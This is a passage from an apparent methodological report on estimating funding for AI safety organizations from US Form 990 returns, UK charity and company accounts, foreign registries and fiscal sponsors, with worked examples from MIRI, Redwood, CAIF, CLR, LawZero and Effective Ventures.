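Organizations fill in Form 990 themselves, and the figures need not be audited. In a ProPublica guide for donors, Laurie Styron, chief executive of the charity watchdog CharityWatch, warns that returns can be inaccurate, incomplete and hard to compare. She is especially critical of the reported fundraising costs, which CharityWatch finds can be "wildly inaccurate" and which she treats as a minimum.

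This is expert opinion, mostly about how organizations divide their expenses. A charity that records a fundraiser's salary as a program cost looks more efficient than it is, but its total expenses don't change, so the error doesn't affect an estimate of the field's total spending. Leaving out a cost or counting it in the wrong year would be more serious.

One way to test the totals is to compare an organization's returns with its audited statements. MIRI's figures for 2023 and 2024 make this possible:

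| | 2023, Form 990 | 2023, audited | 2024, Form 990 | 2024, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions and grants | $1.20M | $1.20M | $0.60M | $0.60M |
| Total revenue | $1.86M | $2.97M | $1.53M | $2.07M |
| Salaries | $4.12M | $4.12M | $4.31M | $4.31M |
| Total expenses | $6.88M | $7.08M | $6.51M | $6.48M |
| Net assets at year end | $19.66M | $19.66M | $15.24M | $15.24M |

Contributions, salaries and net assets match to within a dollar in the two documents. Total expenses differ by 2.7% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. Revenue differs far more, by $1.11 million in 2023 and $0.53 million in 2024, mostly because the documents follow different rules.

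For 2024, the audited statements include an unrealized investment gain of $558,102 that the tax return leaves out. That gain exceeds the revenue gap between the two documents by $27,582, which is almost exactly how much higher expenses are on the return than in the audit. Investment fees are the likely explanation, because the audited statements subtract them from investment income, whereas the return can show them as an expense.

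In 2023 the audited statements also included $224,584 of "contributed nonfinancial assets", or gifts other than money. The contributions reported on the return don't include this amount. Form 990 excludes donated services and the free use of buildings from both revenue and expenses, so the gift was probably one of these. That would explain why the audited expenses were higher that year. An organization that relies heavily on volunteers or free office space will look smaller on its return than in its audited statements.

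MIRI's returns show total salaries rising by only about 4% from 2023 to 2024, but the split between executives and other staff changed sharply. Reported executive compensation rose from $1.31 million to $3.13 million, while other salaries fell from $2.81 million to $1.17 million. The officers named in the 2024 return received about $1.45 million, including benefits, so the executive line must include other people. MIRI most likely added its highest-paid employees to that category. Someone who used the line to measure the cost of management would see it more than double, even if only the classification had changed.

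Part III of the form asks an organization to describe its three largest programs and give the cost of each. The nonprofit tax lawyer Eve Borenstein recommends this page to anyone who wants to know what a group does, but in ProPublica's guide she advises against comparing the costs across charities, because each decides for itself how to group them. The costs can also include money passed to other organizations. For example, a quarter of the cost Redwood reported for its AI research program in 2024 was a $679,955 transfer to Constellation. Part III can help estimators decide whether an organization works on AI safety, but they need to subtract grants from the program costs, as they do from total expenses.

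MIRI is a favorable test because it has an auditor. Its returns and audited statements presumably come from the same books, so agreement between them mainly shows that MIRI copied the totals correctly. The audit is the evidence that the books are sound. Redwood had no audit for 2024, and outsiders can't tell from its return whether the $1.1 million adjustment was right.

### Which line to use

The right line depends on the question. Redwood's 2024 return gives very different answers to three reasonable ones:

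| Question | Line | Adjustment | Redwood, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did donors give? | Contributions | Subtract transfers from other organizations in the total | $9,659 |
| How much work did the money pay for? | Total expenses | Subtract grants to others | $2.24M |
| How much is left for later years? | Net assets | Subtract equipment, buildings and unpaid grants | $6.43M |

Total expenses minus grants paid out are the best measure of yearly spending on AI safety work. They don't jump when an organization is awarded a multi-year grant, and they don't depend on how it divides its costs between programs and management. But they lag behind donors' decisions, so they are a poor guide to whether funding has recently risen or fallen.

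Contributions are the better line to compare with funders' lists, since both record money given. But comparing a single year can mislead, because the filing and the funder's list may date the same gift differently. Redwood's contributions averaged $8.8 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and each year's total differed from that average by more than $500,000.

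## UK charity and company accounts

Some AI safety groups work in Britain and file their accounts there. A charity's accounts usually contain more detail than a Form 990, but a small company without charitable status may leave income and spending out of its accounts.

### The two registers

The Charity Commission registers charities in England and Wales, while Companies House registers companies across the UK. A charity set up as a company files with both. One example is the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) carries both a company number and a charity number.

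The Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent AI systems from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) has a charity number but no company number, because CLR is a charitable incorporated organization and these don't register with Companies House.

An organization's status can also change. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center, was incorporated as a company in June 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. It didn't become a registered charity until January 2025, so anyone who wants its 2023 accounts has to look in Companies House.

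University groups such as FHI and projects hosted by the charity Effective Ventures do not appear in either register under their own names. Effective Ventures' combined accounts cover all the projects it hosts.

An organization's public name can also make its accounts hard to find. ControlAI, a campaign group, is the trading name of Secure Future Research Ltd, according to ControlAI's *Privacy Policy*. For Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, the obvious search result is probably the wrong company. Companies House's *Company Overview for APOLLO RESEARCH LTD (14070094)* lists a single director, appointed in April 2022, and CorpSignals' *Apollo Research Ltd* records an application to close the company. But the AI safety group announced itself in 2023 and was still publishing research in October 2026. Someone tracing the $2,178,700 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the group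 could easily use an unrelated company's balance sheet.

### What a charity's accounts contain

A UK charity's accounts begin with a report by its trustees, who describe the year's work and often where the money came from. Center on Long-term Risk (CLR) explains that it took over a project from a Swiss nonprofit, the Effective Altruism Foundation, in 2021–22. The Swiss foundation went into liquidation in 2024 and passed donations on to CLR. Some of CLR's 2024 income may therefore be money that donors gave to the Swiss foundation in earlier years. A Form 990 would include the same transfer in the contributions line without identifying it.

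Unlike a Form 990, the accounts also show how each restricted fund changed over the year. CLR has one, which it uses to make grants. The fund began 2024 with £128,044, received £136,949, spent £137,486 and ended with £127,507.

Naming funders is common but voluntary. CAIF names Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, as a funder and gives the size of its commitment. CLR also names Macroscopic as a funder but doesn't say how much it gave.

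UK accounts give less detail on pay than a Form 990, which lists officers by name. CAIF, for example, reports that one employee earned between £90,001 and £100,000 and that its key managers received £192,898 in total. UK accounts also have no equivalent of Schedule A's figures on large donors. Charities choose many of their own spending categories, so their accounts are hard to compare line by line.

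Where the trustees' report and the notes to the accounts disagree, the notes are the safer source, because the auditor's opinion doesn't cover the report. For example, CLR's trustees mention three grants totaling £128,874 from its fund, while the notes show £137,486.

Each set of accounts includes figures for the previous year. The Charity Commission's website also summarizes several years at once, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* contains these totals:

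| CLR | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3.38M | £3.04M | £2.31M |
| Spending | £1.72M | £2.01M | £2.36M |

CLR's income fell by 32% over the period while its spending rose by 37%. It had almost no reserves at the start of 2022, since that year's surplus made up nearly everything it held at the end of the year. Part of the 2022 income was probably money the Swiss foundation transferred along with the project. If so, new donations fell by less than 32%.

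### When a UK charity records a grant

UK charities follow an accounting standard called the Charities Statement of Recommended Practice (SORP). Under the version that covers accounts for 2025 and earlier, a charity records income once it has a right to the money, will probably receive it and can measure the amount reliably.

A performance condition delays when a charity records a grant as income, but a restriction on what the money is for doesn't, as the accounting firm Cooper Parry explains in *New Charities SORP 2026*. Other grant terms can also limit when a charity may record the income, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW. One example would be a ban on spending an installment before a particular year.

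The invented $3 million grant, signed in November 2023 and paid in three yearly installments, gives the same result under US and UK rules in the first two of these versions:

| Terms of the agreement | US revenue | UK income |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | $3M in 2023 | $3M in 2023 |
| The funder can cancel each installment if the institute hasn't finished that year's experiments | $1M a year, 2024–2026 | $1M a year, 2024–2026 |
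| No experiments, but the institute may spend each installment only in the year it arrives | $3M in 2023, with restrictions | Most likely $1M a year, 2024–2026 |

In the third version, a US organization treats the timing as a restriction and records the whole grant at once, but a UK charity can treat the timing as a limit on its right to the money and record each installment separately. Adding US and UK income for the same year can therefore mix whole grants with single installments.

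In 2024, CAIF recorded $3.0 million from Macroscopic as that year's part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At year-end, everything owed to CAIF, including prepaid bills, came to only £41,388, so it hadn't recorded any later installments as income. The accounts don't describe the terms that justified this. A US nonprofit that received the same commitment without conditions would have reported close to $11.4 million in the first year.

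A revised SORP applies to accounting periods that start on or after 1 January 2026 (Atkinson and Hashemi, *Charities SORP 2026*, 2026). It has different rules for payments for goods or services than for gifts and grants. According to ICAS's *What's on the horizon for charity reports and accounts?*, the wording on grants with performance conditions is consistent with the old version, so this should change little for most AI safety grants.

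The main exception is an agreement called a grant that is legally a contract. The charity then has to record the income as it delivers what it promised. If an AI company pays a charity to test the company's models, that agreement might be a contract. ICAEW cautions that a performance condition alone doesn't turn a grant into a contract, so each charity has to judge from the terms which one it has.

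### Filing and audit thresholds

In England and Wales, a charity with an income above £25,000 has to send its accounts to the Charity Commission. How closely an outsider checks them first depends mainly on income. The government plans to raise the limits, which ACAT's *Charity Regulation Update* (2025) lists:

| Check | Existing income limit | Planned limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examination, a lighter review than an audit | £25,000 | £40,000 |
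| Examination by a qualified accountant | £250,000 | £500,000 |
| Full audit | £1M | £1.5M |

ACAT, an association of church accountants, gave 1 October 2026 as a possible start date for the planned audit limits but found it unclear what that date would mean in practice. A charity with large assets may need an audit even if its income is below the main income limit. CAIF and CLR each took in more than £2 million in 2024, so both would still need an audit under the planned limits. A charity with an income of £1.2 million might no longer need one.

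Company law is much less demanding than charity law. For financial years that began before April 2025, a company was small if it stayed within two of three limits: £10.2 million in turnover, £5.1 million in assets and 50 employees. The turnover and asset limits have since risen to £15 million and £7.5 million. Small companies usually need no audit, and they can leave the income statement out of their public accounts. They still have to file a balance sheet and state their average number of employees.

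CAIF qualifies as a small company. According to its balance sheet, company law exempted it from an audit but charity law required one. Without charitable status, it could have published its reserves and staff numbers and kept its income and spending private.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024

The pound averaged about $1.28 in 2024. At that rate, the Cooperative AI Foundation had these totals:

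| CAIF, 2024 | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £2,368,177 | $3.03M |
| Total spending | £1,731,887 | $2.22M |
| Grants to others | £1,028,238 | $1.32M |
| Spending on its own work | £703,649 | $0.90M |

Almost all of the income came from one source. CAIF's grant income was £2,360,012, or $3.02 million, and Macroscopic's installment was $3.0 million.

A field total should subtract only the CAIF grants that went to groups it also counts separately. Only two of the recipients named in the notes are AI safety groups likely to be counted that way: MATS Research, a training program, which received £54,544, and Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, a research group, which received £14,533. Another £678,818 went to Harvard and the universities of Michigan and Washington, and £278,142 went to PhD fellowships. A sum of nonprofits' accounts would miss this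 money unless it was counted at CAIF.

Subtracting only the grants to the two AI safety groups leaves £1.66 million ($2.13 million), more than twice what CAIF spent on its own work. The timing is less certain because CAIF records an unconditional grant as spending when it makes the offer, so the universities may spend some of the money in later years.

### Converting pounds to dollars

The choice of exchange rate has a modest effect on a single year's total. In 2024 the pound reached about $1.34 in September and ended the year near $1.25. Converting CAIF's income at those rates gives $3.17 million and $2.96 million, a difference of 7%. Using income instead of spending makes a difference of 37%. The year's average rate is best for income and spending, which build up over twelve months, and the year-end rate suits reserves.

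Comparisons over time need a separate exchange rate for each year. The pound averaged about $1.24 in 2022, so CLR's spending rose by 42% in dollars between 2022 and 2024, compared with 37% in pounds.

Exchange rates can also distort accounts in their original currency. CAIF reports in pounds but receives dollars, and it counts currency gains and losses as part of its spending. It lost £75,637 on currency in 2023 and gained £38,918 in 2024. Spending on its own work appears to have grown by 32%, from £533,680 to £703,649. Without the currency gains and losses, it grew by 62%, from £458,043 to £742,567.

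### Companies that publish only a balance sheet

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research group with organizations in the US and the UK. The UK organization is a company limited by guarantee, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*. This type of company, common among nonprofits, has no shareholders, and its members promise to cover a small part of any debts.

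The organization was formed on 7 August 2024, and its first accounts run to 31 December 2025. Even if the accounts include spending, an estimator has to divide almost 17 months of it between two years. A split by days would put 71% of it in 2025, which is probably too low for a new organization that is still hiring.

If the accounts contain only a balance sheet, they show the company's reserves, which equal everything it has received since it began minus everything it has spent. This figure may be of little use for GovAI, whose *Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the UK company as a subsidiary of the US organization. If the US organization covers the subsidiary's costs, the subsidiary's reserves will stay near zero whether it spends £100,000 or £5 million, and adding its spending to the US organization's would count the same money twice.

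BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a simpler first accounting period. The company, also limited by guarantee, was incorporated on 27 June 2023, and its first accounts run to 30 June 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. Its reserves at the end of that period are therefore one year's surplus or deficit, though the year covers parts of both 2023 and 2024.

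CAIF makes it possible to test how much one can learn from reserves and staff numbers, because it publishes the figures that a small company may hide. The estimates in this table use the $240,000 to $495,000 per person from the headcount method, converted at each year's average rate:

| CAIF | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reserves | −£0.37M | +£0.64M |
| Average number of employees | 5 | 6 |
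| Spending estimated from staff | £0.97M–£2.00M | £1.13M–£2.32M |
| Actual spending | £2.35M | £1.73M |
| Income estimated from staff and reserves | £0.59M–£1.62M | £1.76M–£2.96M |
| Actual income | £1.97M | £2.37M |

CAIF's reserves rose by £636,290 in 2024, so its income must have been at least that much. Its actual income was almost four times as high. CLR's reserves fell by £45,397 in the same year, which shows only that it spent at least that amount, or 2% of its actual spending.

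Cash would be even more misleading, because CLR's cash rose by £449,889 in the same year. The largest reason was that it wrote off £281,849 of the value of its equipment and office improvements, a cost that uses no cash.

Staff numbers narrow the range, but the estimates for 2023 still miss both actual figures. The estimates also rise in 2024, but spending fell by 26%. The 2024 range includes the actual figure only because two errors cancel out. The estimate assumes salaries of at least $150,000, but CAIF's employees cost about $81,000 each, including pensions and payroll taxes. It also leaves out grants, which made up 59% of CAIF's spending.

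If a company publishes only a balance sheet, a grant listed by a funder may be better evidence of the company's size than its accounts are.

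## Recipients in other countries and recipients that are companies

An estimator often has less information about recipients outside the US and UK than a British balance sheet provides. Some countries let nonprofits keep all their figures private. US filings record much of the money that American donors send abroad, but often omit the recipient's name. A US company that receives a grant normally publishes no accounts.

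### Publication rules in seven countries

| Country | Who publishes income and spending | Where | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Registered charities; also federal nonprofit corporations with more than C$10,000 a year from donations or government grants | Tax agency's online list; corporate registrar, on request | LawZero |
| Australia | Registered charities, with full reports from medium and large ones | Charity Register | Good Ancestors |
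| France | Associations with more than €153,000 a year in public subsidies or tax-deductible gifts | *Journal officiel* website | CeSIA, SaferAI |
| Germany | Larger nonprofit limited companies (small ones may publish only a balance sheet); associations and foundations generally don't have to | Company register | KIRA Center |
| Netherlands | Organizations with ANBI status, which makes gifts to them tax-deductible | Their own websites | PauseAI |
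| Belgium | All but the smallest associations | National Bank of Belgium | The Future Society's European branch |
| Switzerland | No general duty for associations or foundations | Only where a group chooses to publish | Simon Institute |

The Canadian and Australian rows follow official guidance. The five European rows summarize general rules and are less certain, so anyone relying on them should check the current limits with the register. The last column shows where each group works, which doesn't establish its legal form.

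Registered charities in Canada file Form T3010. The public can read the form's financial sections and its list of payments to other organizations, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Information available to the public from a registered charity's T3010 return*. Information about donors who live outside Canada is confidential. This is a serious gap when estimating funding for AI safety groups, because many of their donors are American.

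The tax agency can't release information about the 80,000 to 100,000 Canadian nonprofits that aren't registered charities, according to the law firm Blumbergs (2025). Some of them, called "soliciting" corporations, have to send financial statements to the federal corporate registrar instead. Corporations Canada's *What is a soliciting corporation?* defines these as corporations that received more than C$10,000 from public sources, such as gifts from non-members, in one financial year. The duty begins only at the annual meeting after that year ends, so a new group's first accounts may take a while to appear. Corporations Canada requires an audit if a soliciting corporation's revenue is above C$250,000.

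Blumbergs complains that the T3010 collects very little information and that far more is available on US and UK charities. The lack of detail matters less for a field total, which needs only a few lines from each return, than for a donor judging one charity.

In Australia, medium and large charities submit a financial report with their annual statement. It includes a profit and loss statement, a balance sheet, a cash flow statement and notes, according to *Annual financial reports*, from the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC). Large charities need an audit, while medium ones can choose a lighter review instead. Since 2022, charities with revenue of at least A$500,000 have been classed as medium and those with at least A$3 million as large, according to ACNC's *2022 Annual Information Statement (AIS) data*.

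### A charity with readable accounts

Suppose that the invented institute were an Australian charity and that its grant, signed in November 2023, were for A$3 million. The standard financial year runs from July to June. If the institute records the whole grant at once, has no other income and spends evenly within each calendar year, its accounts look like this:

| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Size | Full financial report |
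|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A$3.0M | A$0.30M | Large | Required, with an audit |
| 2025 | 0 | A$0.85M | Small | Optional |
| 2026 | 0 | A$1.20M | Small | Optional |
| 2027 | 0 | A$0.65M | Small | Optional |

The institute's size is determined by its revenue, so it has to give the most detail in the year when it spends the least. Its yearly statements still give total income and expenses, and an outsider can trace all A$3 million of its spending, but most of that spending is not covered by notes or an audit.

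An estimator also has to convert these figures to calendar years. Averaging the two financial years that overlap 2025 gives A$1.03 million, fairly close to the A$1.1 million the institute spent that year.

### LawZero's missing figures

LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design. It had raised US$30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025), implying spending of about $20 million a year. For the 15 staff it had then, that is $1.3 million per person, far above the $495,000 at the top of the headcount method's range. The budget presumably allowed for hiring and computing, and actual spending may have differed from it.

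LawZero's later announcements are no more precise. After a grant from the Gates Foundation, it said it had raised over US$35 million in total. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that LawZero didn't disclose the size of the grant. The $5 million increase from the earlier total is only a rough guide to the grant's size, because both totals are round numbers and other donors may have given in between.

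LawZero's launch statement listed FLI, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as donors, but without amounts. They donated while Mila, a Montreal research center, was incubating the project, so some of them may have recorded Mila as the recipient.

None of these figures is LawZero's income or expenses for a single year. If LawZero is a registered charity, its T3010 will include both. If it is a soliciting corporation without charitable status, researchers have to request its financial statements from the registrar.

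Even with those accounts, an estimator would have to separate gifts from public money. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the full amount as secured, but it is a maximum. At an illustrative rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar, that maximum is about $214 million, nearly twice McAleese's total for the whole field in 2024. None of it is philanthropy, but whatever LawZero receives will be part of its revenue.

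### Grants abroad in US filings

When a foreign group publishes nothing, the tax returns of its American donors may still show what they gave. The amount of detail depends on which form the donor files. Public charities report foreign grants on Schedule F of Form 990, while private foundations file Form 990-PF.

| | Form 990, Schedule F | Form 990-PF |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign organization's name | Left blank | Given |
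| Location | Region only | Address |
| Purpose and amount | Given if the recipient got more than $5,000 that year | Given for every grant paid |
| Unpaid part of a multi-year grant | Included in the first year under accrual accounting | Listed separately from grants paid |

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell charities to leave a foreign organization's name and tax number blank but fill in the rest of the row. Names were already optional in 2008, according to a draft of the IRS's *2008 Schedule F (Form 990) Instructions* (2008). For grants to individuals abroad, charities report only the number of recipients and the total for each region and type of assistance.

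The region helps identify some recipients more than others. "North America" on this schedule means Canada and Mexico, so if FLI paid LawZero directly, a row with that region and a purpose such as AI safety research would be fairly easy to identify. "Europe" includes the UK, so a row for $200,000 of AI safety research there could be a grant to CLR, whose accounts are public, or to a Swiss association that publishes none.

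The Gates Foundation is a private foundation, so its Form 990-PF for the year of payment should list LawZero and the amount of the grant, which LawZero has not disclosed. Tallinn's gifts are harder to trace. LawZero credits one to Tallinn and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. The community foundation files Form 990, so if it paid LawZero directly, its return would show a grant to a recipient in North America without naming LawZero or Tallinn.

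### Sister entities

US taxpayers generally can't deduct gifts made directly to a foreign charity. Some foreign groups therefore have a "friends of" organization, a US charity that raises money for them and sends it abroad. Others have a US sister entity that also runs its own programs. For example, Founders Pledge Inc. (US), which is on LawZero's donor list, is the American arm of a charity that began in Britain. GovAI likewise has a US and a UK organization.

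Suppose a French research group has a US "friends of" organization that raises $1 million in a year. The US organization spends $50,000 on its own costs and sends the other $950,000 to the French group, which spends it within the year. The two organizations' incomes add up to $1.95 million, and so do their expenses. Subtracting the grant from the US organization's expenses reduces the combined expenses to $1 million, which is what donors gave.

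The same money can be counted again if it passes through a third organization. Schedule F also covers grants to a US organization that are meant for a particular foreign group, so if a US charity had supplied the $1 million, it could report a foreign grant. The "friends of" organization would report another, and the French group would report the money as income. Adding the income of all three would give $2.95 million.

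If the French group publishes no accounts, the estimate should include all of the American organization's expenses, because they are the only record of the money. Those expenses still don't include any gifts that European donors made directly to the French group.

A foreign office that isn't a separate legal entity doesn't cause this problem. Its costs are already part of the US organization's expenses, and Schedule F doesn't treat payments to it as grants. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin. If it sets up a German company to run the office, that company may have its own accounts, and LawZero's payments to it could appear in accounts in both countries.

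Consolidated accounts are another source of overlap. They combine a parent and its subsidiaries, so adding a subsidiary's own statement counts the subsidiary twice. An Australian parent charity can attach a consolidated report to its yearly statement, but the ACNC requires the statement's own figures to cover only the parent. An estimator can use the consolidated report alone, or add up the separate statements and subtract transfers between the organizations.

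### Recipients organized as companies

Some AI safety groups start as companies, and others become companies later. In the US, many are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as to shareholders. They don't file Form 990. Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, requires them to report to shareholders on their social purpose every two years, but they don't have to publish the report. A private US company therefore publishes less than even a small British one.

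A group's spending can also disappear from public filings when its work moves from a nonprofit to a company, even if its funding hasn't fallen. Ought, one of the nonprofits in Larks's table for 2021, later spun off its research tool Elicit as a public benefit corporation. Ought's old returns are still available, but no comparable filing shows Elicit's spending.

For a company like this, the main record of philanthropic money is the funder's list of grants, which usually gives the recipient, amount, date and a short purpose. If the funder is a private foundation, its Form 990-PF should confirm the payment. Neither record shows when the company spent the money, so an estimator can only assume, for example, that a two-year grant of $1 million was spent at about $500,000 a year. The part of a recipient-side estimate that covers such grants comes from the funders' records, so it can't be an independent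 check on them.

The total must exclude investment, even when the investor cares about AI safety, because an investor, unlike a donor, gets a share of the company and may eventually make a profit. If a company that tests AI models receives a $500,000 grant, $5 million from investors and $1 million from customers in one year, its philanthropic funding is $500,000, although its spending could be more than ten times that.

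Charities sometimes invest for a charitable purpose, and Schedule F lists these program-related investments separately from grants. The schedule shows the value of the investments a charity holds at the end of the year, not the amount it invested during the year. A $1 million stake held at the same value for five years will therefore appear on five returns, and adding them up would count it as $5 million.

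Adding a company's customer revenue to the estimate can also count donations twice. If a safety company sells a service to a nonprofit, the payment is already included in the nonprofit's expenses.

### How much of the field is outside the US and UK

McAleese's 2025 staff lists don't say where organizations are registered, but one can make a rough estimate by sorting them by their main location. Combining repeated entries and removing companies and government bodies leaves 87 active organizations with 790 full-time equivalents. By this estimate, 11 of them are outside the US and UK:

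| Main location | Organizations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 45 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 20 |
| France | 2 | 19 |
| Canada | 1 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 10 |
| Czech Republic | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 11 (13%) | 109 (14%) |

Another ten organizations, with 58 FTEs, work in several countries or are hard to assign to one country. The Future Society, for example, has both American and European operations. Counting all ten as foreign would raise the foreign share to 24% of organizations and 21% of staff. The lists probably also miss foreign groups, since they include neither Good Ancestors nor the KIRA Center.

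The staff share may be a poor guide to the share of money, because Western donors probably fund little of the work in China. At $240,000 to $495,000 per person, the 64 FTEs in the other five countries would cost $15 million to $32 million a year. That estimate includes only $2.4 million to $5.0 million for LawZero, whose original budget implied about $20 million. Using the budget figure for LawZero raises the total to between $33 million and $47 million. LawZero could therefore be the largest foreign nonprofit missing from a total built only from US and UK accounts.

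## Projects inside fiscal sponsors and universities

A list of US and UK filers also misses some American and British groups because they aren't separate legal entities. Some are part of a university, and others have a fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that receives and spends money for a project with no tax-exempt status of its own. Their money appears in the university's or sponsor's accounts, but usually mixed with the money of other projects.

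### The two main forms of fiscal sponsorship

A team can accept charitable grants without setting up a nonprofit by signing an agreement with an existing one, called a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor receives and holds the money, pays salaries and bills, files returns and checks that the team spends the money on a charitable purpose. Convergence Analysis offers these services to AI safety teams (*Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research*). Donors legally give to the sponsor, so the sponsor reports their gifts on its own Form 990, as the D.C. Bar explains.

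Comprehensive fiscal sponsorship, or Model A, is one of the two most common forms of fiscal sponsorship, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). The project becomes a program of the sponsor, and its staff are the sponsor's employees. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, the founders generally give up ownership and control but can have the project transferred to another qualified sponsor.

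In the other form, Model C, the project is a separate entity that handles its own taxes and liabilities. The sponsor receives donations for the project and regrants them to the entity. *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*, from the sponsor network NNFS, calls this a pre-approved grant relationship. The sponsor can withhold the money if the entity breaks the agreement, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*.

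Suppose donors give $1 million to a project, the sponsor charges an 8% fee, and everyone spends the money within the year. In the Model C column, the project is a US nonprofit that files its own return.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's contributions | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sponsor's grants to others | 0 | $920,000 |
| Sponsor's other expenses | $1,000,000 | $80,000 |
| Project's own revenue | No return | $920,000 |
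| Project's own expenses | No return | $920,000 |
| Sum of revenues | $1,000,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Sum of expenses, minus the regrant | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither column shows the fee separately. It is part of the donors' $1 million, and the sponsor spends it on accountants, insurance and its own staff. It belongs in the total because the project would otherwise have to buy these services itself.

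Under Model A, an estimator misses the whole $1 million if the sponsor isn't on the list of AI safety organizations, which is likely when the sponsor mostly hosts other kinds of projects. An estimator can also count the money twice by including the sponsor's return and then adding the budget on the project's website. Under Model C, an estimator who subtracts the regrant undercounts the funding if the project files nothing. If the project were a company or a foreign association, for example, the estimate would include only the sponsor's $80,000.

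### Effective Ventures

Sponsors report their finances in aggregate on Form 990, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*. A UK sponsor's accounts can be more useful because the sponsor may keep a separate restricted fund for each project.

Effective Ventures is two affiliated charities, one in the UK and one in the US, that hosted projects connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The Charity Commission's *Effective Ventures Foundation* gives the UK charity's spending for the year to June 2025 as £37.5 million. That total is a poor guide to spending on AI safety, partly because it includes an £8.6 million fall in the value of Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford.

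The notes in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) break the spending down by fund. The previous year is easier to use, because most of the projects were still there:

| Fund | Spending, year to June 2024 | Work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | £2.45M | Nearly all |
| BlueDot Impact | £0.54M | Most |
| Forethought Foundation | £0.60M | Some |
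| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | £0.07M | Some |
| Longview Philanthropy | £1.36M | Some |
| 80,000 Hours | £4.39M | Some |
| EA Funds, grants | £4.62M | Some |
| Other restricted funds | £15.04M | Little |
| Central costs | £6.07M | Shared |
| Wytham Abbey, designated fund | £0.15M | None |

The last column is a judgment based on the charity's descriptions of its projects. Longview advises philanthropists and researches catastrophic risks, including AI. 80,000 Hours gives career advice. EA Funds makes grants for global poverty, animal welfare and the effective altruism community as well as for the long-run future. Forethought is hard to classify because its focus changed. The trustees describe its traditional focus as broad, but by early 2025 it was studying the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.

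Counting only GovAI and BlueDot gives £3.0 million. Adding every fund marked "some" raises the total to £14.0 million, with 80,000 Hours and EA Funds accounting for £9.0 million of the increase. The true total could be higher still, because the excluded funds include the Centre for Effective Altruism, which later set up a team to run AI events.

EA Funds needs a second adjustment because many of its recipients publish their own accounts. The charity's grants that year included £173,196 to ARC and £78,717 to FAR AI, a research nonprofit. Across all its projects, only £1.68 million went to individuals, who file no accounts. Replacing EA Funds' £4.62 million with this £1.68 million lowers the top of the range to £11.1 million, but also excludes grants to small groups that publish no accounts.

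The project figures don't include central costs. The charity's central office charges projects for some of its services, and the accounts record these charges as reductions in project income rather than as expenses. GovAI and BlueDot made up about 10% of spending from restricted funds, so a proportional share of central costs would add £0.62 million to their £3.0 million. Their true share may be higher, since passing donations on to other charities presumably takes less administration than employing researchers.

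The same practice makes the income column almost useless for measuring what donors gave. Forethought had income of minus £147,720 in the year to June 2024, although it spent about £600,000. Central charges or transfers out must have exceeded its new donations.

The spending figures are better but not exact. For the year to June 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism's spending is £6.9 million in the note on funds and £8.1 million in the note on activities. This £1.2 million difference matters much less than deciding how much of 80,000 Hours to include.

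The UK and US charities also pay each other. In the year to June 2025, the UK charity received £1.07 million from the US charity and granted it £1.75 million. Adding their accounts without removing these payments would overstate both combined income and combined spending by £2.8 million. The UK charity was the sole member of the US charity until December 2022, and its accounts probably included the US charity's figures until then, in which case adding the two sets of accounts for earlier years would count those figures twice. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists income of £140.6 million in the year to June 2022 and £62.0 million the next year, and the removal of the US charity's figures may explain part of that drop.

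### Ashgro

Ashgro is a US sponsor that hosts only AI safety projects, so deciding what to include is much easier. According to Intellispect's *Ashgro Inc*, its 2023 return names these projects:

- Orthogonal, a research team
- Stampy, which answers newcomers' questions about AI safety
- AISS, which subsidized mental health care for AI safety researchers
- The Fund for AI Safety, Apart Research, ALTER, Robert Miles's YouTube channel, Timaeus and Kairos, which the return lists together as other programs

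Readers could disagree about whether to count the mental health program or ALTER, which also works on biological risks, but neither is likely to change the total much.

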